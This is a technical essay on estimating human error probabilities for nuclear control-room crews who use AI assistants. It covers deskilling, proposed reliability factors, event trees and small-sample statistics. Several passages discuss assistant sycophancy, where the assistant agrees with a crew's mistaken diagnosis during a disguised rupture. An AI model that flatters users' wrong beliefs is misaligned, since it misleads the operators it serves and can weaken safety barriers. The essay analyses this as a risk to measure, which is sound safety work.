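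Detection rates may also hide changes in what doctors find. A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors found more large adenomas without the software, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the researchers did not randomise the patients, so they may have differed between rooms with and without the software.

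The clearest case of forgotten skills comes from an older study that didn't involve AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer withdrew it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A decade of disuse is a much more plausible cause of real skill loss than three months of part-time help.

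### Failure to learn a skill

The evidence that assistants can prevent learning is stronger, because some of it comes from randomised trials. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers had to use an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

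Quiz scores seemed to depend on how engineers used the assistant. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so stronger engineers may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. The quiz also came too soon to show what the engineers would remember a month later.

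*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A trainee operator could likewise perform well every day with an assistant and never learn to work without it. AI devices that help detect adenomas raise the same concern. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% of examinations at US veterans' hospitals that received the devices. An accompanying editorial warned that such devices could hide trainees' lack of skill until the devices were removed.

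But people can also learn from an assistant. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), researchers gave 64 junior eye doctors two weeks to build a system that recognises cataracts. With ChatGPT, 87.5% finished the project, compared with 25% without it. After a two-week break, 41.2% of the successful ChatGPT users completed a new project without any language model, but the rest could not.

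Unplanned outages provide further evidence of learning. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US research organisation NBER, describes software that suggested replies to customer-service workers and raised their productivity by 14% on average. During outages, workers who had used the software still did better than before they received it. The gain was larger for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. The software was trained on successful conversations, so weaker workers were in effect copying their best colleagues. Routine conversations let them practise this often, whereas a reactor crew may never face a real tube rupture.

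### Short-term drops after a switch

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closest to simulating a sudden loss. They gave people fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5, which already had the answers, in a sidebar. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In their first experiment, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, and GPT-5 could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion.

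The second experiment corrected this by testing all participants before any of them had GPT-5. Among 585 people, those who had been given GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it, a smaller but still significant difference. The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without GPT-5.

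These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they can't show a lasting loss of skill. People without GPT-5 had also just practised 11 similar problems by themselves, which may account for much of the difference. Participants received the same pay whatever they answered and could skip problems without penalty, whereas a crew in an emergency would have a much stronger reason to persist.

Removing an assistant does not always cause a measurable drop in performance. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study of software developers in Italy after the country banned ChatGPT. The quantity and quality of their work did not change significantly overall, and less experienced developers improved. The study covered only a short period, and some developers may have bypassed the ban.

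No one appears to have published a comparable study of control-room crews or maintenance technicians, so an analyst would have to treat any increase in these workers' unassisted error rate as an assumption to test.

### Why average availability hides the risk

Suppose a crew's human error probability (HEP) for a task is 0.01 with an assistant and was 0.05 without one when the plant adopted it. After several years of assistance, the unassisted HEP has risen to 0.10. The assistant is available 99.5% of the time, so it is down for about 44 hours a year. If its failures have nothing to do with emergencies, the average HEP is

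0.995 x 0.01 + 0.005 x 0.10 = 0.01045

If the crew had kept its skill, the average would be 0.0102. The crew's unassisted error rate has doubled, but the average has risen by only 2.5%, which is far too little to notice in a plant's records.

The calculation changes if the emergency itself can disable the assistant. A fire or a loss of outside power might cut the network connection just when the crew needs help. The analyst then needs the probability that the assistant is unavailable in that particular event:

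| Chance that the event disables the assistant | HEP if the crew has kept its skill | HEP if the crew has lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0102 | 0.01045 |
| 10% | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| 100% | 0.050 | 0.100 |

If the network always fails in the event, the HEP is 0.10, nearly ten times the average. With these values, the plant would have been safer in that event if it had never adopted the assistant, because the HEP would still be 0.05. Not adopting the assistant is safer whenever the chance of losing it in the event is above about 44%.

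A risk model should therefore have separate HEPs for work with and without the assistant, and should include the power supplies and network connections that the assistant needs. Without these, it will also underestimate the chance that several human actions fail together. Suppose an accident path requires two crew actions whose errors are otherwise independent. Multiplying their average HEPs gives a chance of about 0.00011 that both fail. When the network is down, each action has an HEP of 0.10, so the chance that both fail is 0.01, about ninety times as high.

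Availability records don't cover unnoticed degradation, because a server that returns bad answers still counts as available. Crews who trust a degraded assistant could have a higher human error probability (HEP) than if they had no assistant. An analyst would need to estimate how long the degradation could last before a test revealed it, much as they would for an incorrectly reassembled standby pump.

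### Drills without the assistant and local backup

Normal operation provides almost no data on unassisted work. With 99.5% availability, a crew that did a task 200 times a year would do it without the assistant about once a year. Plants would have to get the data from simulator drills, starting before they adopted the assistant so that they had a baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the human error probability from 0.05 to 0.10, they would need more than 400 runs before adoption and as many afterwards. Few plants could do this alone, but they could pool their results or look for earlier signs of decline, such as crews taking longer to reach a diagnosis.

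A drill in which instructors announce at the start that the assistant is unavailable would test whether the crew can still do the task. Switching the assistant off halfway through would also test whether the crew can take over an unfinished diagnosis. A drill with a weakened assistant would show whether the crew notices that its performance has dropped. Trainees could also qualify without the assistant before they are allowed to use it, which would be a more direct remedy for the failure to learn than later practice. It is unproven whether drills would preserve skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling.

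A plant could also run a smaller language model on its own computers as a backup. Suppose that the backup works in 90% of the events that disable the main assistant, and that crews using it have an HEP of 0.03. The HEP in those events would fall from 0.10 to 0.037 for a crew that has lost skill, and from 0.05 to 0.032 for a crew that has kept its skill. The backup would not help if it lost power in the same event, so it would need an emergency power supply as well as independence from the outside network.

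The display should show operators when the backup has taken over. Operators would notice an outage, but they may not notice if the software silently switches to a weaker model, and they may trust its answers as much as the main assistant's. The plant would also have to test the backup separately, since it could make different mistakes. Printed procedures need neither power nor a network, but a crew that seldom uses them may be slow to find the right page.

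## Proposals for adding AI advice to human reliability methods

A risk model that treats assisted and unassisted work separately needs a human error probability (HEP) for assisted work, but nobody appears to have measured one in a control room. Several analysts have instead proposed ways to fit AI advice into existing human reliability methods. Their proposals are based on expert judgement, and their numbers are illustrative.

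The most detailed proposal is on the Nuclear AI Wiki, which also contains the *Automation Bias* and *Sycophancy* entries. The wiki draws on six reports written in 2026 by Michael Hildebrandt of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE). Its *Report 5* page summarizes the fifth, which covers human reliability, but the full report does not appear to be public. According to the summary, all the values are illustrative because there were no data from tests of AI in nuclear work as of April 2026.

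The wiki's details are not always consistent, so it is best treated as a working document. One page proposes a performance shaping factor (PSF) for how specific a recommendation is, while *Report 5* has one for whether it is correct. The wiki also calls the fifth function of IDHEAS-ECA "teamwork", while Hildebrandt's conference paper *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (2026) uses the NRC's name, "interteam coordination".

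### Where each method could include advice

SPAR-H needs the simplest change. In the Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H* entry, Hildebrandt adds multipliers for the assistant's reliability and the operator's trust to the existing eight. But the method's treatment of dependence is a problem. SPAR-H adjusts an HEP according to whether an earlier action failed, but with an assistant, the chance of error also depends on whether the advice was right and how the operator responded. A crew that misses the rising level in generator A and then hears from the assistant that B is leaking is probably more likely to fail than if only one of these had happened, and SPAR-H has no separate value for the combination.

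An analyst could represent these combinations without changing SPAR-H by giving right and wrong advice separate branches in the event tree and filling in a worksheet for each. Hildebrandt's *PSA Integration* entry in the Nuclear AI Wiki also argues for a new model because the dependence between operator and assistant is between zero and complete. That reason is weaker, since SPAR-H already has three levels between those two.

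For IDHEAS-ECA, Hildebrandt treats the assistant as a member of the team. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* entry adds four ways to fail, which could occur in a tube rupture as follows:

- Detection: after many useless comments from the assistant, the crew stops reading them and misses one about the level in A.
- Understanding: the crew thinks the assistant can see live plant data when it has only what they typed.
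- Decisionmaking: the crew follows a wrong recommendation without checking it.
- Teamwork: the crew disagrees with the assistant, and accepts or dismisses its advice without finding out why they differ.

Hildebrandt considers IDHEAS-ECA the most natural method to extend, partly on the view that its teamwork function already covers interaction within a crew. But the NRC defines that function as coordination between separate teams, and an assistant that one crew consults at its own desks may not count as a second team. The other three failures still fit the method.

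An analyst would also have to avoid counting one wrong answer twice. If the assistant wrongly names B, the crew may believe that B is leaking, which is a failure of understanding, and then decide to isolate it, which looks like a failure of decisionmaking. If the analyst entered a probability of 0.02 under each function, the total for this one mistake would be about 0.04.

In ATHEANA, wrong advice can be part of an error-forcing context. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA* entry suggests that analysts ask which plant conditions could make the assistant wrong, how its answer would fit the crew's expectations, and what would lead the crew to follow it. An analyst who asked these questions would arrive at the disguised rupture in which the assistant agrees with a crew that suspects only a steam line break. The ATHEANA extension is probably the most useful of the three at present, because analysts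 can use it to identify scenarios to test in a simulator without error probabilities.

According to the Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, Hildebrandt recommends using ATHEANA to identify the dangerous scenarios, then IDHEAS-ECA to show how a crew could fail in them, and finally SPAR-H to provide the human error probability. Starting with scenarios makes sense, but Hildebrandt also rates SPAR-H as the only one of the three that can't handle the combination of earlier action, advice and response at all. The final number would therefore come from the method least suited to the problem, unless the analyst had already put the advice into the event tree.

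### Four proposed performance shaping factors

The Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* entry proposes four new factors. To use one in a calculation, an analyst has to be able to rate it before an accident, and needs data to set its multiplier. The factor also has to cover something that the existing factors leave out. The definitions below are Hildebrandt's, and the other columns are inferences from them:

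| Proposed factor | Can an analyst rate it before an event? | What it overlaps with | Data that could set its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reliability: the chance that the advice is right for this type of task | Yes, by testing the assistant on that scenario | Reliability of information in IDHEAS-ECA | Repeated answers to realistic questions about the event |
| Trust calibration: how well the operator's trust matches the assistant's reliability | Only indirectly, from behaviour in a simulator | System reliability; experience and training | How often crews follow right and wrong advice |
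| Communication quality: how clear and specific the answers are | Partly, from a sample of answers | Ergonomics and interface; work processes | Trials of the same advice in different wording |
| Recommendation specificity: whether the answer recommends a particular action | Partly, from a sample of answers | Communication quality | Trials that vary how specific right and wrong advice is |

System reliability describes how often the advice is right, and a single multiplier on the human error probability (HEP) would hide the difference between right and wrong advice. For example, if the HEP is 0.01 when the advice is right and 0.40 when it is wrong, and the advice is wrong 5% of the time, the average HEP is 0.0295. If the unassisted HEP is 0.05, the multiplier would be 0.59, but each crew's HEP would be either a fifth of the unassisted value when the advice is right or eight times that value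 when it is wrong.

The average HEP is misleading when the assistant advises on two actions in the same accident. Multiplying the two averages gives a probability of about 0.0009 that both actions fail. But if the assistant misdiagnoses the accident, its advice may be wrong for both. If its advice is always right for both actions or wrong for both, the probability is 0.95 x 0.01² + 0.05 x 0.40², or about 0.0081, which is about nine times as high. An event tree with a branch for wrong advice would include this effect.

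Trust calibration partly overlaps with reliability as a factor, because it compares the operator's trust with the assistant's reliability. If an upgrade halved the number of wrong answers, a crew that had trusted the assistant too much might become well calibrated without changing its behaviour. An analyst who then improved the ratings for both factors would count the upgrade twice.

A single multiplier also can't distinguish too much trust from too little. Bye separates trustworthiness (how well the system performs) from trust (the user's attitude). Too much trust raises the human error probability (HEP) when the advice is wrong, and too little raises it when the advice is right. Measuring adoption and resistance rates separately, as in the dermatology experiment with citations, would show which problem a crew has.

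Communication quality overlaps with several existing factors. *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* (Boring, 2010) matches the factors in different methods and places communications under SPAR-H's work processes and the human-system interface under its ergonomics factor. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025), a paper on people who remotely supervise automated vehicles, treats the format and content of messages as part of the system's design. An analyst could therefore enter the same vague answer from an assistant under ergonomics, work processes and the new communication factor.

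Counting the same problem under three factors could greatly inflate the estimated human error probability (HEP). In SPAR-H, rating the interface as poor raises the HEP for diagnosis from its nominal value of 0.01 to 0.10. If the analyst also rates work processes as poor, which doubles the HEP, and gives poor communication an invented multiplier of 5, the product of the three multipliers is 100. With SPAR-H's correction for three or more adverse factors, the HEP is about 0.50.

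Recommendation specificity is already part of Hildebrandt's definition of communication quality, but its effect also depends on whether the advice is right. Hildebrandt argues that wrong advice is more dangerous when it is specific, which is plausible because a crew can act on a valve number but not on a suggestion to monitor the plant. For the same reason, specific advice is probably more useful when it is right. A simulator trial could test Hildebrandt's claim by giving some crews a wrong valve number and others a vaguer wrong answer. If 40% of crews followed the specific advice and 20% followed the vaguer advice, researchers would need about 80 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

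Correa-Jullian and colleagues propose a different factor, "system maturity", for the automated driver. It covers the data the system has been exposed to, its test results, and the conditions for which it is certified. A plant could document all of these before an accident, but an assistant with a long and successful test record could still be wrong about a disguised rupture.

### The four-branch tree

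In *PSA Integration*, Hildebrandt splits each decision that involves AI advice into four branches, based on whether the advice is right or wrong and whether the operator follows or overrides it. Following wrong advice and overriding right advice can lead to errors, while the other two branches count as successes.

Real outcomes are less tidy. A crew that rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, and a crew that rejects the right generator may change its mind in time. The following example, with invented numbers, allows for both in 1,000 tube ruptures where the assistant is wrong 10% of the time:

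| Advice | Crew's response | Ruptures | Failures to isolate the right generator in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | 882 | 0 |
| Right | Overrides | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong | Follows | 36 | 36 |
| Wrong | Overrides | 64 | 4 |

The crew fails in 9 of the 900 ruptures with right advice (0.01) and 40 of the 100 with wrong advice (0.40). That makes 49 failures in 1,000 ruptures, an HEP of 0.049. These probabilities apply to the human failure event already in the risk model, so the tree does not need the three new events that Hildebrandt also proposes.

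The tree needs extra branches for cases where the crew doesn't consult the assistant, the assistant doesn't answer in time, or the answer is right but leaves out a necessary step. An analyst who put incomplete answers in the "right" branch would have to raise that branch's error probability.

### How often an assistant can be wrong and still help

The same tree shows when an assistant reduces the overall HEP. Let *h* be the HEP without the assistant, *a* the probability of failure when the advice is right, *b* the probability of failure when it is wrong, and *w* the probability that it is wrong. The HEP with the assistant is

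(1 - w) x a + w x b = a + w x (b - a)

The assistant helps if this is less than *h*. Assuming that wrong advice is worse than right advice, so that *b* is greater than *a*, this means

w < (h - a) / (b - a)

If the unassisted HEP in the example is 0.05, the break-even point is 0.04 / 0.39, or about 10%. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would reduce the HEP to about 0.03, while one that is wrong 20% of the time would raise it to about 0.09. The break-even point changes greatly with the assumptions, all of which are again illustrative:

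| Situation | *h* | *a* | *b* | Break-even share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 10% |
| Crew catches more of the wrong answers | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 21% |
| Crew always fails when the advice is wrong | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Easier task | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 1.3% |
| Disguised rupture | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |

An assistant has to be far more accurate to help with a task that crews already do well than with one they often get wrong, because there are fewer errors left to prevent. In a disguised rupture it could be wrong almost half the time and still help, but it would probably be wrong more often there than in ordinary ruptures. Estimates of *w* therefore have to come from tests of the particular event, and estimates of *b* from tests with realistic errors, because errors planted in easy cases would probably make *b* too low.

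The inputs can also affect one another. Stein warns of "learned carelessness", in which people who use a reliable system stop checking it because they rarely find a mistake. Suppose an upgrade halves the assistant's error rate from 10% to 5%, but crews check less and their failure rate with wrong advice doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. The HEP would rise slightly, from 0.049 to 0.0495, so the upgrade would not improve safety.

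Hildebrandt reports that, in a preliminary analysis, the assistant's reliability and automation bias contribute most of the uncertainty in the results. That is plausible if the assistant is often wrong. But with the example's values of *a* and *b*, if the assistant is wrong less than about 2.4% of the time, most failures occur when its advice is correct. An analyst then needs good data on how often crews override correct advice.

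Until such data exist, Hildebrandt suggests assuming pessimistic values for reliability and automation bias and checking whether the assistant would still help. If an analyst kept the example's other values but assumed that the crew fails every time the advice is wrong, the assistant would help only if it were wrong less than 4% of the time. About 75 correct answers in a row to independent, representative questions about the event would show this with 95% confidence. A plant could run that test without a simulator crew.

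The analyst also has to be cautious about the unassisted HEP, *h*, which here means choosing a low value, because a high one makes the assistant look more useful. In other analyses, the cautious choice is often a high HEP. If crews without an assistant really fail 2% of the time rather than 5%, the assistant would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time, which would take about 300 correct answers in a row to show. The analyst would also need some evidence for *a*. If crews often misread or overrode right advice, *a* could exceed *h*, and the assistant would do harm however accurate it was.

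The GAINE framework of Boring and colleagues includes tests that could supply most of these values. Automated tests in a realistic workflow could estimate *w*. Comparative user studies could estimate *h*, *a* and *b* if they included a group without the assistant. Tracking the assistant's performance over time would show when *w* changed.

### The case for keeping existing methods

Bye, who works at the same institute as Hildebrandt, sees less need for new methods. Most modern methods start with the human's role, so Bye argues that analysts can still use them when the technology changes. Bye accepts that automation can create new failure modes, but suggests that building it with AI may not add any others.

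Much of the evidence on assistants fits this view, since people also follow wrong advice from discrete aids, override correct advice, and miss problems that the aids do not flag. Sycophancy fits less well because alarms have no equivalent, but it results in fixation, a human failure that existed long before AI.

Bye and Hildebrandt may disagree less than they appear to. Bye's argument mainly concerns whether existing methods can describe what the operator does, while Hildebrandt is also concerned with how to calculate the probability of failure. A method can describe a failure well even if nobody has the data to estimate how often it happens. Bye also argues that verification and validation requirements should not change with the technology and should apply to the whole system in use with its users. An assistant's developer would therefore need more than tests of the model alone.

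Boring raised a more general doubt about adding performance shaping factors. By 2010, some methods used a single factor and others used 50 or more. SPAR-H had grown from six factors to eight during its development, and some analysts wanted a ninth. Boring described an analysis of 82 incident reports from US nuclear plants, in which analysts had rated the SPAR-H factors for 651 subtasks. For diagnosis, ratings for available time and stress correlated at 0.67, and those for training and work processes at 0.55.

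If two factors partly describe the same condition, multiplying by both exaggerates its effect. William Galyean had therefore proposed using only three factors: the individual, the organisation and the environment. The correlations don't prove that analysts double-counted, since lack of time can cause stress and both can separately make errors more likely. Boring also cautioned that the incident reports often had little detail about human performance. But the results are a good reason to check a new factor for overlap before giving it a multiplier.

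Long before anyone proposed language-model assistants for control rooms, Boring concluded that a detailed estimate is no more accurate than a rough screening value if the method's PSFs have no solid basis in data. The same applies to the four new factors, so multipliers for trust calibration and communication quality would make an HEP look more precise without making it more accurate.

Boring accepted long lists of factors for some purposes, such as helping analysts find possible errors and helping designers remove them. A designer who learns that the error messages are unclear can rewrite them, but wouldn't know what to change after learning only that the "environment" is poor. The proposed AI factors could similarly serve as a checklist without multipliers. If reviewers found that an assistant gave vague answers about valves, its designers could fix the problem without knowing how much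 the vagueness raised the HEP.

### NuHF-Claw: restricting an agent when human error is likely

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, use error probabilities for a different purpose. Their system predicts an operator's HEP during the work and uses it to limit what an AI agent may do. It works in five steps:

1. Software identifies the event from live plant data.
2. An agent matches the written procedure to the buttons and menus that the operator has to use.
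3. A simulated operator works through those steps to estimate how long they will take. It runs on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, attention and action.
4. A language model rates the conditions that affect performance and estimates the probability of a cognitive failure, following IDHEAS-ECA. This takes less than 150 seconds.
5. A "safety gate" combines that probability with the chance of running out of time and compares the result with a preset limit.

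If the risk is low, the system may help the operator navigate the screens. If it is high, the system can only suggest actions, along with an explanation of the risk, and the operator has to approve them.

The time estimate follows NRC guidance and uses a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail of slow responses than a normal one. Its shape parameter is 0.28. If the median time to isolate a generator is 20 minutes and the crew has 30, the chance of running out of time is about 7%.

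Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor design. They trained three graduate students in nuclear science and offered them an incentive to finish quickly. The students carried out reactor shutdown procedures while software recorded their screens and cursor movements. They also marked each step on a card before and after doing it, a practice that the researchers say effectively eliminated errors of omission.

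The number of participants is unclear. The researchers describe three students who each spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task, at most two hours in total, but report about three hours of data and later refer to six participants. Either sample would be far too small to check a predicted error probability, and the participants were not licensed operators.

Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely matched the cursor records and that the predicted workload agreed with questionnaires. The system also identified a sequence of 11 screen interactions as a likely source of error. These results concern the system's model of the operator. The researchers conclude that the system can restrict unsafe recommendations, but they report no comparison of operators' errors with and without the gate.

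Such a comparison would also need to examine a problem with the gate's design, which requires human approval when the system predicts that the human is likely to make a mistake. If the human error probability is high because the operator is overloaded, another decision could add to the workload, and the operator might approve a wrong suggestion without checking it. Asking a second, less busy person might be safer, although that person's errors would not be fully independent of the operator's.

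## Whether a numerical error probability is meaningful for open-ended advice

Some of the probabilities needed for the break-even calculation may be impossible to define or measure. A probability of failure refers to a defined set of occasions, but an operator can ask an assistant anything. The advice also depends partly on the operator's wording, so an analyst can't simply assign separate failure rates to the assistant and the operator. Bye's contrast between answers that are right 94% of the time and plant failure rates of around one in a million raises a further doubt.

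These objections rule out a single error rate for open-ended advice in general, but analysts could still estimate a human error probability (HEP) for a particular event if they had a lot of evidence.

### Which occasions the probability covers

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies ideas from traditional software engineering to this problem. A reliability figure needs an operational profile, which describes the demands users make and how often they make each one. The probability of failure is the average chance that the system fails on a demand, weighted by how often each demand is made. Two people using the same software can therefore face different probabilities of failure. Zhao proposes a research programme and has not yet validated a complete method.

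Nobody knows the operational profile of an assistant that answers any question. A plant could restrict the assistant to a list of tasks, such as explaining alarms and finding procedure steps in a dozen named events. Bye's example is a machine-learning program that controls a tank's level, which engineers can test because its inputs and outputs are limited. An assistant is harder to confine because operators can word a permitted question in countless ways. A restricted assistant also couldn't help with unlisted faults, which may be the ones where a crew most needs advice.

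A risk model's human failure event already defines what counts as one trial. In the tube rupture example, each rupture is one trial, whether the crew asks the assistant ten questions or none. The trial ends when the crew isolates the right generator or runs out of time. The probability that the crew fails is therefore as well defined with a particular assistant as without one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. They assume tasks are independent only if each one starts in a new session with no memory of the others, so the messages within a conversation can't count as separate trials.

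The test cases also have to match real use. Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often the system fails. In a study of nine large IBM programs that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers therefore can't estimate an assistant's error rate by counting the strange answers they have provoked from it.

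Testers can still use difficult cases if they correct for how rare those cases are. Suppose crews with an assistant fail in 1% of ordinary ruptures and 50% of disguised ones, and the testers run equal numbers of each. The raw failure rate is 25.5%. If only 5% of real ruptures are disguised, the human error probability (HEP) is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3.5%. If 10% are disguised, it is 5.9%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often real ruptures are disguised, which testers can't measure in a simulator.

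### Measuring the crew and the assistant together

An assistant's answers depend on how crews word their questions, so a developer can't tell from its own test questions how often the assistant would mislead crews. Zhao likewise argues that accurate responses alone can't establish the reliability of work that includes human review.

Researchers can avoid this problem by treating the crew and the assistant as one system and counting how often the crew fails to isolate the right generator in time. They then don't have to decide whether a failure began with a leading question or a bad answer.

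In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) estimated how a discrete medical aid changed readers' decisions. They reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support, and warned that common assessment methods can miss cases where an aid makes decisions worse. A control-room study could not easily collect this much data, because each trial occupies a whole crew and a simulator.

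The result of a joint test applies only to the combination tested. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) point out in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that if an AI system keeps learning, any analysis of how people interact with it will quickly be out of date. A plant can reduce this problem by keeping one version of the model until it has tested the next, but its crews would then have to wait for improvements.

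Researchers could make the tests cheaper by taking the first question each crew asked from simulator recordings and putting each one to a new model hundreds of times. They could then estimate how often the new model misleads crews who word their questions in those ways. They would still need new simulator runs, because a crew's later questions depend on the first answer, and 14 crews provide only 14 first questions.

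### Whether other barriers are independent of the advice

Bye's two figures measure different things. The 94% is a share of answers, while the risk from an accident path also depends on how often the accident begins and what else has to fail. Suppose an assistant is right 94% of the time, and the crew follows its every answer and makes no other mistakes. With the rupture frequency and equipment failure rate from the first tube rupture example, core damage by this path would occur 0.002 x 0.06 x 0.01 times per reactor-year, or 1.2 times per million reactor-years.

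A plant can have a very low accident rate even if its assistant has a 6% error rate. Bye similarly notes that where other systems work in parallel with the AI, the safety claim may rest on those systems.

This reply fails if wrong advice also weakens the other barriers, as the crew's mistaken diagnosis did at Three Mile Island. Suppose that in 10% of the ruptures where the crew follows wrong advice, it also turns off the equipment that would have prevented core damage. The chance that this equipment is unavailable then rises from 0.01 to 0.109, and the path's frequency rises to about 13 in a million, eleven times as high.

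One assistant can affect more than one barrier in several other ways. A supervisor who checks the crew's diagnosis may have read the same answer. The technicians who serviced a backup pump may have used the same assistant, and so may the engineers who revised the emergency procedure. Bye warns of hidden links between systems and of common-cause failures that nobody has considered. Before multiplying the probabilities, an analyst would have to check whether the assistant's advice could have influenced each barrier. Automatic protection that the crew can't switch off is the easiest barrier to defend, because it works whatever the crew believes.

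### How many trials a small probability needs

If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 - *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical studies. For larger samples, the answer is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback start from this rule in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

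| Independent trials, all without failure | Upper 95% bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The first two rows match the number of crews in the two largest tests of human reliability methods. Supporting an HEP of 0.001 for one event would take more than 200 studies the size of the larger one, all without a failure. If the US fleet had 500 crews, each would have to handle the same event six times without failing.

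Repeated runs by the same crew also provide less information than the same number of runs by different crews. Zhao notes that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Suppose 20 crews do 100 runs each, and the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.1. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + 99 x 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 183 independent trials. If there were no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability would be about 1.6%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000 independent trials.

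Analysts can combine a small sample with earlier knowledge, but the estimate may depend mostly on that knowledge. Suppose one analyst starts with an expected HEP of 0.01 and another with 0.10, and both see 14 runs without a failure. With one plausible choice of starting distributions, their new estimates are about 0.009 and 0.042. After 3,000 runs without a failure, both would be about 0.0003. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of starting distributions and report the range of results, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the starting assumptions.

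A small sample gives a relatively more precise estimate when the error probability is large. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* includes a scenario in which seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling in time. The 90% interval for that human error probability spans only a factor of two. For ten runs without a failure, the interval is 0.0002 to 0.17, nearly a thousandfold range.

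Researchers could measure crews' responses to right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice may often lead to failure, so even a small study could give a useful estimate of the failure rate. If 8 of 20 crews failed after wrong advice, the 95% interval would be wide, from 19% to 64%, but still useful. Automated tests could show how often the assistant is wrong. But if another 20 crews received right advice and none failed, their failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Separating the two cases therefore makes it practical to estimate the failure rate after wrong advice, but it can't show that the overall human error probability is small.

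### The same doubts about ordinary human reliability analysis

Even without an assistant, the human error probabilities (HEPs) used in human reliability analysis don't always refer to one well-defined set of occasions. The NRC says its own risk models often use a single HEP for several different contexts, which could make the estimated risk too high or too low.

In the International HRA Empirical Study, thirteen teams of analysts estimated human error probabilities for the same events without knowing how the crews at Halden had performed. After the researchers excluded the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the rest still typically differed by a factor of about 100 in the tube rupture scenarios and about 10 in scenarios where the steam generators lost their water supply. Many teams gave estimates that were too low for the hardest tasks. No method gave consistently cautious estimates,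 which undermines the common practice of using a method for screening because its estimates are supposedly high.

The study also cast doubt on how methods treat dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. All seven crews that missed the first deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had assumed that missing the first deadline made a second failure much more likely. The NRC concluded that analysts should also consider new information that could help a crew recover. An assistant could provide such information or reinforce the original mistake, so a fixed level of dependence would be no more reliable for assisted crews.

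Because nearly every team in the international study used a different method, the researchers couldn't tell whether the methods or the analysts caused the differences in results. In a later study at a US plant, researchers assigned most methods to at least two teams. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that nine teams predicted the performance of four licensed crews. Teams using the same method usually agreed to within about a factor of ten, and most teams ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. But all four crews failed the hardest task, and many teams had underestimated its human error probability. The teams also disagreed about the easiest task, which suggests that analysts don't share a baseline error probability for good conditions.

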